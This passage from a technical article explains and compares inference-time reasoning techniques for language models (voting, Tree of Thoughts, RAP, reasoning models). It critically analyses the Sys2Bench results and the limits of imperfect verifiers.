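In practice, wrong chains often agree, for example when a problem's wording can lead most of them to the same misreading. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists confident majority errors as the typical failure of self-consistency. A large majority shows that the model is consistent, but it is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

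#### Voting on the Game of 24

Voting also assumes that correct answers agree, and this puzzle breaks that assumption. Imagine that five chains end like this:

- (13 − 9) × (10 − 4)
- (10 − 4) × (13 − 9)
- 4 × (9 + 10 − 13)
- 4 × (10 − 4)
- 4 × (10 − 4)

The first three are correct. The last one makes 24 but uses 4 twice and leaves out 9 and 13. A vote that compares the expressions as text still returns this incorrect one, by two votes to one.

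More votes wouldn't necessarily fix this. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) works out the general case. If 60 percent of a model's answers are valid but split evenly between two forms, each form gets 30 percent, and a single wrong answer with the other 40 percent will win given enough votes. A program could treat the first two expressions in the list as the same, but the third is a different solution. Yao and colleagues took the most common of 100 chains for each puzzle and got 9 percent right. Voting has the same problem on Blocksworld, where many different plans can reach the goal.

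### Tree of Thoughts

Both techniques so far let the model run to the end before anything judges its work. In Tree of Thoughts, an ordinary program stops the model after each step, asks it to rate its own partial solutions, and decides which ones to continue. The program needs four things:

- **A step size.** A step has to be small enough for the model to suggest several different ones and large enough for it to judge their promise. In the Game of 24, a step is one operation.
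- **A proposer.** This is a prompt that asks the model for possible next steps.
- **An evaluator.** This is a second prompt to the same model, which asks how promising a partial solution looks.
- **A search rule.** Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for this puzzle, which takes all the partial solutions of one length, keeps the best few and extends each of them. The number it keeps is the beam width, and the number of steps is the depth.

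For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposer might return these six steps. The last column is the ground truth, which the program doesn't have.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes, 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |
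| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |

The evaluator then rates each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The prompt encourages it to try a few combinations quickly and to rule out sets that are plainly too big or too small. Yao and colleagues asked for each rating three times and kept the five best partial solutions.

That cut removes only one of six candidates, so two dead ends would remain even with a perfect evaluator. The evaluator matters more at the second step, where five partial solutions get six proposals each and the program drops 25 of the 30 candidates. If "13 − 9 = 4" survives, the proposer can complete the solution in two more steps. At the end, the program takes the best-rated partial solution and has the model write it as a single expression.

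With six proposals per call, the search uses 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 proposal calls. These produce 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 candidates, which need 198 rating calls. Writing the final expression takes one more call, for a total of 210 per puzzle. Published figures vary with the counting method. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports an average of 109 calls, while *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 candidates with four calls each, or 280.

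GPT-4 solved 74 percent of the hard puzzles with a beam width of five, and 45 percent with a beam width of one. To test whether the proposer or the evaluator mattered more, Yao and colleagues replaced each in turn with the weaker GPT-3.5. The search still solved 64 percent with the weaker evaluator but only 31 percent with the weaker proposer, because the evaluator can't select the right step if it is never proposed.

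A bad evaluator can still make results worse. On small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows the most promising path until the evaluator rates it hopeless, then goes back to try another. Some answers were rare or obsolete words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". GPT-4, as the evaluator, classified "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", so the program abandoned correct paths.

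#### How errors build up with depth

A search that commits to one path can't undo a wrong choice, so it has to choose correctly at every step. If it has a 90 percent chance of doing so each time, its chance of still being on a good path is 66 percent after 4 steps (0.9<sup>4</sup>) and 12 percent after 20 (0.9<sup>20</sup>). Parashar and colleagues used a depth of 4 for the Game of 24 and 20 for trip planning, so the same technique has very different odds of success on the two tasks.

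A wider beam makes the search more likely to succeed, because the search fails only when it drops every good path. If a beam has a 2 percent chance of losing its last good path at each step, it has a 67 percent chance of still having one after 20 steps. Parashar and colleagues kept 5 partial solutions on most tasks and 10 on planning tasks, which have more possible actions at each step.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are final and independent. A bad operation is final in the Game of 24, but in Blocksworld the hand can usually put a misplaced block back with extra actions. Independence is doubtful because the same model proposes and rates every step. If it has a mistaken preference for some kind of move, its ratings will repeatedly favour that move, and extra width will help less than calculated. Parashar and colleagues suggest that this kind of accumulating bias may be one reason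 Tree of Thoughts did worse on their longer problems.

### RAP

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) adds a prediction of what each step will lead to. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) use one language model as both an agent that proposes actions and a simulator, which they call a world model. Given the current state and an action, the simulator describes the new state.

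The definition of a state depends on the task. In Blocksworld, it is the arrangement of the blocks, and an action moves one of them. In a word problem, it is the set of quantities worked out so far, and an action is a smaller question, such as how many cookies Beth baked. In ProntoQA, it is the fact being considered, and an action is a choice of the next rule to apply. For the Game of 24, the natural state is the list of numbers left.

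The program scores each step with a number called a reward and uses the rewards to decide where to search next. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for games such as Go have used. Each round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** The program starts from 4, 9, 10, 13 and follows the most promising known actions until it reaches a state that it hasn't explored further.
2. **Expansion.** The agent proposes several actions from that state, and the simulator writes down the numbers left after each.
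3. **Simulation.** The program plays on to the end, taking the action with the best immediate reward each time. From "4 + 9 = 13", for example, it might continue with 13 + 13 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16.
4. **Back-propagation.** The program uses the rewards along this path to update its estimate of every action on it. If the reward reflects the failure to reach 24, the estimate for "4 + 9" falls.

The selection phase has to balance actions that have done well against actions that it has hardly tried. For each action it calculates

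Q + w × √(ln N ÷ n)

and takes the action with the highest result. *Q* is the estimated future reward of the action, *N* is the number of visits to the current state, *n* is the number of times the search has tried this action from there, and *w* sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose the program has visited the starting state 10 times. It has tried "4 + 9" 8 times, with an estimate of 0.6, and "13 − 9" twice, with an estimate of 0.5. If *w* is 1, "4 + 9" gets 0.6 + √(2.30 ÷ 8) = 1.14 and "13 − 9" gets 0.5 + √(2.30 ÷ 2) = 1.57. The program tries "13 − 9" next, although its estimate is lower. Tree of Thoughts with a beam cannot do this, because a partial solution that it has dropped never comes back.

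After a fixed number of rounds, the program picks one path. Hao and colleagues tried following the best estimates from the start, taking the path to the most visited endpoint, and taking the path from the round with the highest reward, and the last usually worked best. When a problem needs only a final answer, as in school mathematics, the program can also combine the answers from all rounds.

Hao and colleagues ran 10 or 20 rounds on Blocksworld, and Parashar and colleagues ran up to 10 on all their tasks. If the agent proposes four actions at each of the three steps in this puzzle, the first round produces 12 candidates. Each candidate takes one call to propose, one to predict and one to rate, so the round takes 36 calls. Ten rounds would take up to 360 calls, though later rounds reuse part of the tree.

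#### Why RAP needs token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Two of RAP's rewards come from these probabilities. The first is the probability that the model gives to an action. For the second, the program asks the model "Is this reasoning step correct?" and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes". A third reward is the share of repeated predictions that agree, and a fourth can be any rule that suits the task, such as the number of goal conditions that a Blocksworld arrangement already meets.

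The action probabilities matter a great deal in Blocksworld. In tests by Hao and colleagues, RAP solved 88 percent of a set of short problems when it used both the action's probability and the goal count, but 21 percent when it used only the goal count. The program also helped RAP on these problems by offering the agent only legal actions and adding a very large reward whenever the predicted arrangement met the whole goal. Part of RAP's success there therefore comes from the rules of Blocksworld rather than from the model.

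RAP relies on the model's probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return only its text. Parashar and colleagues cite this reliance as their reason for running RAP only on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of their models. Access can't be the whole explanation, since anyone can also download the two larger Llama models. The computation needed to run a search on those models probably played a part. RAP ran on only eight of the eleven tasks because someone has to write prompts that turn each task into states and actions.

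To work around the missing probabilities, *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) has the model write out a score for each step and uses that instead. *MASTER* (2025) questions RAP's practice of playing each path to the end only once, since a single playthrough may be a poor estimate of how good an action is.

### Reasoning models

Tree of Thoughts and RAP need an outside program to keep track of the search. *Algorithm of Thoughts* showed early on that a model can carry out a search within a single answer. The prompt contained examples in which a person tried a first operation, found that it did not lead to a solution, and tried a different one. GPT-4 then wrote its own searches in this style and solved 71 percent of the hard puzzles in one call, compared with 69 percent for Tree of Thoughts in the same study.

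The study also trained GPT-3.5 on 900 examples. Training on ordinary chains of thought raised its success rate on the Game of 24 from 3 to 12 percent, while training on written-out searches raised it to 63 percent. A model can therefore learn to search, at least on one kind of puzzle, from texts that include dead ends as well as solutions.

Developers mainly use reinforcement learning to build the reasoning ability of models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The prompt doesn't need to include examples of a search. Parashar and colleagues, for example, gave o1 only the problem and the required answer format.

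On this puzzle, such a model might write that 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, try a few combinations, note that none gives 24, and start again with 13 − 9. The bad first step adds only a few lines to the output. The process takes one call, and the model's own output determines what it tries, when it gives up on a path and when it stops.

This freedom can also cause failures. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, GPT-4 ran out of space before finding a solution on 9 percent of the puzzles. On another 3 percent it found a solution but kept searching without reporting it, and on 4 percent it had the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, but a long search in one answer can fail in these ways however the model learned to search.

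### What is still in use in 2026

The four techniques date from 2022 and 2023, and their ideas have lasted better than their original forms. According to Raschka's *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026), every major provider now uses some kind of inference-time scaling. Chain of thought now usually comes from a reasoning model that writes its steps unprompted. Self-consistency is still common, and newer versions don't fix the number of chains in advance. *Best-of-∞* (2025), for instance, keeps sampling until the leading answer is statistically clear, which saves calls on easy questions. Tree search is now more of a research topic. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) still uses the Game of 24 as an example, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) compares RAP with its successors.

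*ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) collects nine such methods in one software library and compares some of them. The methods differ in what they require from the company that runs the model.

| Method in *ThinkBooster* | What it does | What it needs besides the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Self-consistency | Nothing |
| Best-of-n | Samples several solutions and keeps the one with the highest score | Nothing, if another model does the scoring |
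| Beam search | Tree of Thoughts with a beam | The ability to write the start of the model's answer |
| Extended thinking | Makes a single chain longer | The ability to write the start of the model's answer |
| Dynamic exploration | Tries alternatives only at steps where the model is uncertain | Token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the answer |

The third column shows much of why some techniques are still used outside laboratories. Voting works with any model, but step-by-step search requires stopping the model, choosing a step and having the model continue from there.

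In the tests by Smirnov and colleagues, beam search often did worse than best-of-n and even self-consistency, although it used much more computation. The exception was mathematics, where beam search gave the best results when it used a process reward model, a separate model trained to score individual steps. The gains were small on GPT-OSS-120B, a large reasoning model. Beam search raised its score from 70.3 to 73.2 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 83.5 to 87.8 percent on a set of programming problems. Smirnov and colleagues tested mainly mathematics, programming and science, so their results provide little evidence about planning or common sense.

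Users mostly encounter these methods as a setting. A higher effort level or a longer thinking budget lets a reasoning model write more before it answers. Some products also have a "Pro" mode. *ThinkBooster* can add such a mode to an existing model by running between the user's application and the model. The application sends its question to a different web address, which specifies the method and the scorer, and gets back an ordinary answer. The user can also set the beam width and a token limit.

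Step-by-step search is harder to add to reasoning models than to the models Yao and colleagues used. A prompt can make an ordinary model put each step on its own line, but a reasoning model's long internal text follows no fixed format. Smirnov and colleagues found it difficult to tell reliably where one step ends and the next begins, which a program must do before it can rate the steps.

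## The same techniques on eleven tasks: Sys2Bench

Parashar and colleagues ran chain of thought, self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts on all eleven Sys2Bench tasks with nearly the same settings. If Tree of Thoughts does well on one task and badly on another, the difference is therefore more likely to come from the tasks than from how different research groups set up the method.

### Tasks, models and settings

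Six of the tasks are familiar by now: GSM8K, ProntoQA, StrategyQA, the Game of 24, bin packing and Blocksworld. The other five are:

- **AQuA** (arithmetic) consists of algebra word problems with five answers to choose from, so guessing gets 20 percent.
- **HotPotQA** (common sense) asks questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The answer is a few words long.
- **Trip Plan** (planning) gives a list of cities, the number of days to spend in each and the direct flights between them. The solver has to put the cities in a workable order.
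- **Calendar Plan** (planning) gives several people's schedules and asks for a time when all of them can meet.
- **Rubik's Cube** (planning) describes a scrambled 2×2 cube in text and asks for the turns that solve it. The task comes from *Everything of Thoughts* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Five of the seven models are ordinary language models: Meta's Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The other two, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, are reasoning models. Comparing the three Llama models shows how a technique's value changes with model size.

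| Technique | Setting | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One attempt | The five ordinary models |
| Self-consistency | Five attempts and a vote | The five ordinary models |
| Tree of Thoughts | Beam width 5 on most tasks, 10 on planning | The five ordinary models |
| RAP | Up to 10 rounds of search | Llama 3.1 8B, on eight tasks |
| Reasoning model | One attempt, with no solved examples in the prompt | o1-mini and o1 |

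The temperature was 0.8. Testing three techniques on five models and eleven tasks gives 165 scores. RAP adds 8 and the reasoning models add 22, for a total of 195.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the study in 2026. The scores discussed here come from the February 2025 version. All seven models date from 2024.

### Results by category

In the table, the columns for the three techniques show GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in percent, except in the ProntoQA row, where they show GPT-4o's.

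| Category | Task | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Tree of Thoughts | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 92.6 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Arithmetic | AQuA | 73.6 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Logic | ProntoQA (GPT-4o) | 91.8 | 91.4 | 32.8 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Common sense | HotPotQA | 38.6 | 40.6 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| Common sense | StrategyQA | 76.6 | 76.0 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
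| Algorithms | Game of 24 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 42.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Algorithms | Bin packing | 31.0 | 41.0 | 53.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Planning | Blocksworld | 18.4 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 48.3 | 99.2 |
| Planning | Trip Plan | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 24.0 | 58.3 |
| Planning | Calendar Plan | 26.0 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Planning | Rubik's Cube | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

#### Arithmetic

On GSM8K, the choice of technique makes little difference to a capable model's score. GPT-4o-mini's three scores are within two points of each other, and the largest Llama model scored 97.5 percent with self-consistency and 96.0 with Tree of Thoughts. The choice makes a much larger difference for the 8B model, which scored 79.8 percent with chain of thought, 86.7 with self-consistency, 60.0 with Tree of Thoughts and 87.3 with RAP.

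Parashar and colleagues write that language models struggle with tree search in arithmetic, but their AQuA scores mostly contradict this. Tree of Thoughts raised the 405B model from 78.0 to 85.8 percent and GPT-4o-mini from 73.6 to 81.1, and only GPT-4o's score fell, from 79.9 to 78.0. Voting over five reasoning chains did about as well as the search on the first two models and better on GPT-4o, so the search had little advantage even where it raised scores.

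#### Logic

Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Game of 24 from 14.0 to 62.0 percent but cut its accuracy on ProntoQA from 91.8 to 32.8 percent. It also cut the 405B model's accuracy on ProntoQA, from about 91 to about 62 percent. Voting made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy there.

According to Parashar and colleagues, the models failed to explore the reasoning paths and pick the right one. A likely reason is that a logical step can be correct but useless. In the example about Fae the cat, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but doesn't help, and an evaluator that checks only validity will approve it. In the Game of 24, by contrast, the evaluator judges whether the remaining numbers can still reach the goal of 24. The ProntoQA scorer also marks the whole chain, which penalizes detours more.

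#### Common sense

Tree of Thoughts lowered HotPotQA scores on all the larger models, though by less than a point on the 70B model. GPT-4o fell from 52.9 to 38.2 percent and the 405B model from 41.0 to 31.5. A search produces many additional facts. Parashar and colleagues point out that the task requires short answers and that additional facts often lead a model to make things up.

The effect of Tree of Thoughts on StrategyQA depended on who made the model. It raised the 70B Llama model from 61.5 to 82.0 percent and the 405B model from 76.0 to 79.5, but lowered GPT-4o from 79.2 to 73.5 and GPT-4o-mini from 76.6 to 67.5. The models may really respond differently to the technique, or the difference may come from the experiment, which did not use the same signal to rank partial solutions for every model. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

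#### Algorithms

The Game of 24 is where tree search did best.

| Model | Game of 24, chain of thought | Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts | Bin packing, chain of thought | Bin packing, Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0 | 59.0 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.0 | 69.0 | 45.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 77.0 |

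With a single chain of thought, the 405B Llama model solved only one more Game of 24 puzzle in a hundred than the 8B model, though it has about fifty times as many parameters. With Tree of Thoughts, the larger Llama models did far better than the 8B model. These results conflict with the paper's general claim that chain of thought and self-consistency improve with model size while Tree of Thoughts does not. The claim fits Trip Plan, where Tree of Thoughts scored 32.5 percent with the 70B model and 29.5 percent with the 405B model, but not the algorithmic tasks or GSM8K.

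Parashar and colleagues also write that chain of thought and self-consistency underperform on the algorithmic tasks. But on bin packing with GPT-4o, self-consistency scored 86.0 percent and Tree of Thoughts 77.0. This is surprising because a problem can have several correct packings, which should split the vote as multiple correct answers do in the Game of 24. Perhaps GPT-4o kept returning the same packing, or perhaps the vote compared only the number of bins, which is the same for all the best packings.

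They attribute the 8B model's failure to its size, which they say keeps it from judging steps accurately. Other studies give at least as much reason to blame the steps it proposes. When Yao and colleagues tested a weaker model in each role, performance fell much more when it proposed steps than when it evaluated them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) also separates the two roles, and finds that larger models' advantage lies in generating steps rather than in telling good ones from bad. Sys2Bench used one model for both roles, so its scores cannot show which one the 8B model failed at.

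#### Planning

On Blocksworld, Tree of Thoughts helped the weak models and hurt the strong ones. The 8B model rose from 3.5 percent with chain of thought to 13.9 percent with Tree of Thoughts, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 18.4 to 23.1. The 405B model scored 52.1 percent with self-consistency but 19.9 with Tree of Thoughts, and GPT-4o scored 41.5 and 12.4. A model that solves almost no problems has little accuracy to lose from a search, but one that can already write a good plan in one go may do worse when a program interrupts it after each action.

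The differences are smaller on the two scheduling tasks. The 405B model scored 27.0 percent on Trip Plan with chain of thought, 34.3 with self-consistency and 29.5 with Tree of Thoughts. On Calendar Plan it scored 44.8, 45.6 and 40.0 percent, respectively.

RAP raised the smallest model, the 8B, to 46.8 percent on Blocksworld, the best result for any search on a planning task and higher than GPT-4o scored with five votes. On the Rubik's Cube, no model scored above 0.6 percent with any technique. Every score was either 0.0 or 0.6, so 0.6 presumably means one solved cube.

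#### Reasoning models

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that progress on planning had been slow since GPT-3. o1 broke clearly from that trend, solving 99.2 percent of the Blocksworld problems, where the best result from an ordinary model was 52.1 percent. It also nearly doubled GPT-4o's best score on Calendar Plan. Trip Plan remained difficult, with o1 scoring 58.3 percent. Newer models have improved further, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes GPT-5-mini as succeeding on standard planning tasks.

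The gains were small on common-sense tasks, where extra reasoning doesn't supply facts the model never learned. On StrategyQA, o1 got 81.0 percent, while GPT-4o got 79.8 with voting and the 70B Llama model got 82.0 with Tree of Thoughts. On HotPotQA, o1-mini got 35.0 percent, less than GPT-4o-mini got with a single chain of thought.

On ProntoQA, o1 scored 74.0 percent and GPT-4o 91.8. This doesn't necessarily show that o1, which was trained to reason, is worse at simple deduction, because the two models had different prompts. GPT-4o saw solved examples, which show how to lay out the chain of reasoning that is scored, and o1 saw none. OpenAI also hides much of o1's reasoning, so o1 could have lost credit for an argument it had worked through correctly if it left an obvious step out of its visible answer. A fair comparison would give both models the same examples or score only "true" and "false"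 for both.

The samples probably differed too. All of o1's and o1-mini's scores outside planning are whole numbers, while the other models' scores on several of the same tasks have decimals. This suggests that Parashar and colleagues tested the two expensive models on only 100 or so problems per task. Even so, the 18-point gap on ProntoQA is too large to put down to chance. But o1-mini's leads over o1, 77 to 73 on the Game of 24 and one point on AQuA, may well be chance. Parashar and colleagues overlook the AQuA result when they state that o1 did better than o1-mini on every task except the Game of 24.

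### Why tree search fell behind on longer problems

Parashar and colleagues sorted the 405B model's results on Trip Plan and Blocksworld by problem length, meaning the number of cities to visit or actions to take. Tree of Thoughts did well on short problems. Its advantage shrank beyond about four steps, and on longer problems it fell below chain of thought, which also used far fewer tokens.

Depth also helps explain the differences between tasks. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) lists the Game of 24 as three steps deep and Blocksworld as 5 to 15. With the larger models, Tree of Thoughts gained a lot on the Game of 24 and lost a lot on Blocksworld. But depth can't be the only factor. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and the larger models lost almost nothing there. The ProntoQA question about Fae takes two deductions, yet GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed on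 ProntoQA.

The paper's explanation is that a model's bias towards certain steps acts at every step of the search, and the errors add up. The paper presents this as a finding in one heading ("Inference-time compute scaling is limited by LLM bias") but calls it a potential explanation when discussing the depth result.

The more careful wording is right because the experiments measured final accuracy, not the choices made along the way. Accuracy would also decline with depth without any bias, because independent mistakes add up over a long problem.

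Widening the beam should help a good deal if the mistakes are independent, and much less if the model keeps making the same one. Testing beam widths of 5, 10 and 20 on the same problems would therefore help distinguish the two accounts, but Parashar and colleagues used one width per task.

Blocksworld allows an even more direct test. A conventional planning program can work out, for any arrangement of blocks, how many actions remain until the goal. Researchers could run it on every partial plan in the search and record where things went wrong:

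1. If none of the proposed actions brings the blocks closer to the goal, the proposer failed.
2. If one of them does but the program drops it, the evaluator failed.
3. If the program keeps it and the plan still fails, the search probably ran out of steps or an illegal action crept in.

The paper's discussion of planning offers a second explanation, which is that models often fail to generate accurate actions. Asking for more varied proposals might help a biased model, which can generate several good actions but keeps choosing from a narrow set. But a model that tracks the blocks' positions incorrectly will propose illegal actions however varied they are, and would benefit from a reliable record of the current arrangement.

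### Why RAP did well on Blocksworld

RAP keeps such a record in its predicted states, and Parashar and colleagues credit its success to this use of the model as a world model. That is a reasonable guess, since a solver that tracks which blocks are free is less likely to try to lift one from the bottom of a stack.

The original version of RAP also used the rules of Blocksworld to list the legal actions and count the goal conditions met. With this set-up, Hao and colleagues found that a 33-billion-parameter model solved an average of 64 percent of problems that take two, four or six steps, while the same model failed almost completely with chain of thought. They also found that the model's own preference for an action was a good guide near the goal but less reliable further away, where a count of satisfied goal conditions is most useful.

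If the 8B model had similar help in Sys2Bench, its jump from 3.5 to 46.8 percent reflects the legal moves and the goal count as well as the model's predictions. The other tasks suggest that prediction alone isn't enough. In the Game of 24, predicting the next state takes only a simple calculation, but RAP solved 1 percent of the puzzles, fewer than chain of thought. It also solved 1 percent of the bin packing problems. On GSM8K it scored 87.3 percent, barely ahead of self-consistency at 86.7, and on StrategyQA it scored 58.5 percent, where guessing gets about 50.

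These tasks differ in how easily a program can measure partial progress. In Blocksworld, a goal with three conditions can be one-third or two-thirds complete. In the Game of 24, the remaining numbers 10, 13 and 13 don't correspond to any fraction of a solution, and an expression that equals 23 is no closer to correct than one that equals 7.

Tree of Thoughts could be given the same help. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* describes a Blocksworld version in which the prompt restricts the model to valid kinds of action, the model estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and an outside environment checks whether the plan has reached it. Running Tree of Thoughts and RAP with identical lists of legal actions and identical rewards would show how much of the 33-point gap between them on the 8B model comes from the search method.

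### The Rubik's Cube and the retrieval claim

Every model and every technique failed on the Rubik's Cube, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to a lack of spatial understanding. They also argue that language models, including reasoning models, rely on retrieval instead of true understanding. As evidence, they compare the moves that three models generated with the move sequences common in online guides to solving the cube. About 75 percent of GPT-4o's moves matched popular ones, as did about 90 percent of o1-mini's and about 20 percent of o1's.

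These numbers suggest that GPT-4o and o1-mini lean on familiar sequences, but it is hard to know how much because the comparison has no baseline. Turning three faces is enough to solve a 2×2 cube, and each face can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn. With only nine possible moves, even a correct solution will share some short runs of moves with popular sequences. The 75 and 90 percent figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same measurement for solutions from an ordinary cube-solving program.

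Most people also solve the cube by reusing popular sequences. They memorise a set and learn to recognise which one the current position needs. A model that fails with the same sequences is therefore missing the ability to match a sequence to a position, which the percentages don't measure. One way to measure it would be to give a model many different scrambles and check whether its moves change, and whether they change in the right way.

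The main problem for the claim is o1, which reused popular moves far less than the other two models and still solved at most one cube. If retrieval were the reason for the failures, o1 should have done noticeably better, so something else must be stopping it.

Difficulty keeping track of the cube is a plausible explanation for the low scores. In Blocksworld, an action moves one block and leaves the rest where they are. Each turn of a 2×2 cube moves four corner pieces, which carry 12 of the 24 coloured stickers. A model that places each moved sticker correctly 99 percent of the time would have the whole cube right 89 percent of the time after one turn and 55 percent of the time after five. If the model can't tell what the cube looks like after a few turns, it can't tell whether the next turn is a good one. RAP has the model write out each predicted state, and its score of 0.6 percent is consistent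 with this explanation, although it ran only on the 8B model.

Ding and colleagues took most of this work away from the language model. They trained small neural networks on the puzzle, used them to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and wrote the resulting path into the prompt, including the state after each step. The language model had to look for errors in the path and then give the answer. If it found an error, the search ran again from just before that point. This method did much better than chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts on three puzzles, including the cube. The result shows that a solution is within reach when something else predicts the states and does the searching, but it doesn't show which of these two abilities the language model lacks. A simple way to find out would be to ask a model for the position after a single turn.

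Even if the retrieval claim were true of the cube, that would be weak evidence that it is true of language models in general. The cube is the only task in the suite on which everything tested failed. The same o1 model solved nearly every Blocksworld problem, and the analysis of popular moves does not explain how.

### How far the conclusions reach

The study's main conclusion, which the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) repeats, is that no single technique does well across all the tasks. The scores support it well, since the same search with the same model gained 48 points on one task and lost 59 on another. The paper gives no error bars, but these differences are too large for that to matter. A lead of a point or two, like RAP's over self-consistency on GSM8K, means very little, because at a temperature of 0.8 even a single chain of thought would get a somewhat different score on a second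 run.

The conclusions about categories are weaker than those about tasks. Those about logic rest on ProntoQA alone, and o1's scores on the planning tasks range from 0.6 to 99.2 percent, so its performance on planning is hard to summarize. The conclusions about RAP apply only to the 8B model. RAP might have helped a larger model on the Game of 24, as Tree of Thoughts did, or hurt one on Blocksworld.

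Parashar and colleagues also argue that simply scaling inference-time computation is not the solution. Their experiments compared techniques that use different amounts of computation, but ran each technique at one setting (five samples, one beam width per task, or up to ten rounds). Testing the effect of more computation would require running the same technique with several computation budgets on the same problems. The depth experiment varied the length of the problem but kept the budget fixed.

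The reasoning models complicate the argument further, because they wrote far more text per problem than GPT-4o and scored much higher on bin packing, Blocksworld and Calendar Plan. Parashar and colleagues answer that o1 combines longer reasoning with reinforcement learning, a combination they consider promising. That may be right, but o1 differs from GPT-4o in training, prompt and reasoning length, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

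## Checkable answers and what a verifier adds

In most of the Sys2Bench runs, either the model rated its own partial answers or finished answers were selected by vote. Parashar and colleagues argue that without verifiers or outside models to guide the reasoning, "performance gains disappear". Knowing the most a verifier could add helps in judging that claim.

### A perfect verifier

Suppose a model answers a question *n* times, independently, with a chance *p* of being right each time. All *n* answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one is right with probability

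1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The expected best-of-n score assumes a verifier that always recognises a right answer. If the probability *p* that each answer is right is 0.4 and the model answers five times, the expected score is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 0.92. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over the same five answers has only a 0.32 chance of being right.

| How to score five answers, if each has a 0.4 chance of being right | Chance of success |
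|---|---|
| Average: the chance for a single answer | 0.40 |
| Majority vote between two possible answers | 0.32 |
| Best-of-5: at least one answer is right | 0.92 |
| Worst-of-5: all five answers are right | 0.01 |

More samples widen the gap, since the vote tends to 0 and best-of-n tends to 1.

Solving the formula for the number of samples shows that a 95 percent chance of at least one right answer requires ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) samples, rounded up. That is 6 samples if *p* is 0.4, 59 if it is 0.05 and about 3,000 if it is 0.001. *OptScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when to stop sampling, replacing 1 − *p* with the chance that a sample's verifier score falls below a chosen threshold.

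Putting a model's average accuracy on a benchmark into the formula overestimates its best-of-n score, because some problems are much harder than others. A model with 40 percent accuracy might solve 40 percent of the problems every time and the rest never. Its best-of-5 score would then be 40 percent, while the formula would give 92 percent.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

Suppose that 5 percent of the candidate answers are right, and that the verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts 45 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so about 32 percent of the accepted answers are right. With 10,000 candidates, it accepts 450 right answers and 950 wrong ones, which is the same share.

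| Samples | Perfect verifier | This verifier, picking at random among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |

The last column assumes that the method picks any sample at random when the verifier accepts none.

Cutting the false acceptance rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the limit from 32 to 83 percent. Accepting every right answer would raise it only to 34 percent. The limit also depends on how often the model's answers are right. If 40 percent of the candidates were right, 86 percent of those the original verifier accepted would be right. The same verifier is therefore much less useful on hard problems, where people most want extra samples to help.

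Voting among the accepted answers can get past the limit. If the 95 wrong answers scatter over many different numbers, the 45 right ones will usually be the largest group. On a yes/no question, the 95 wrong answers are all the same, so they win the vote.

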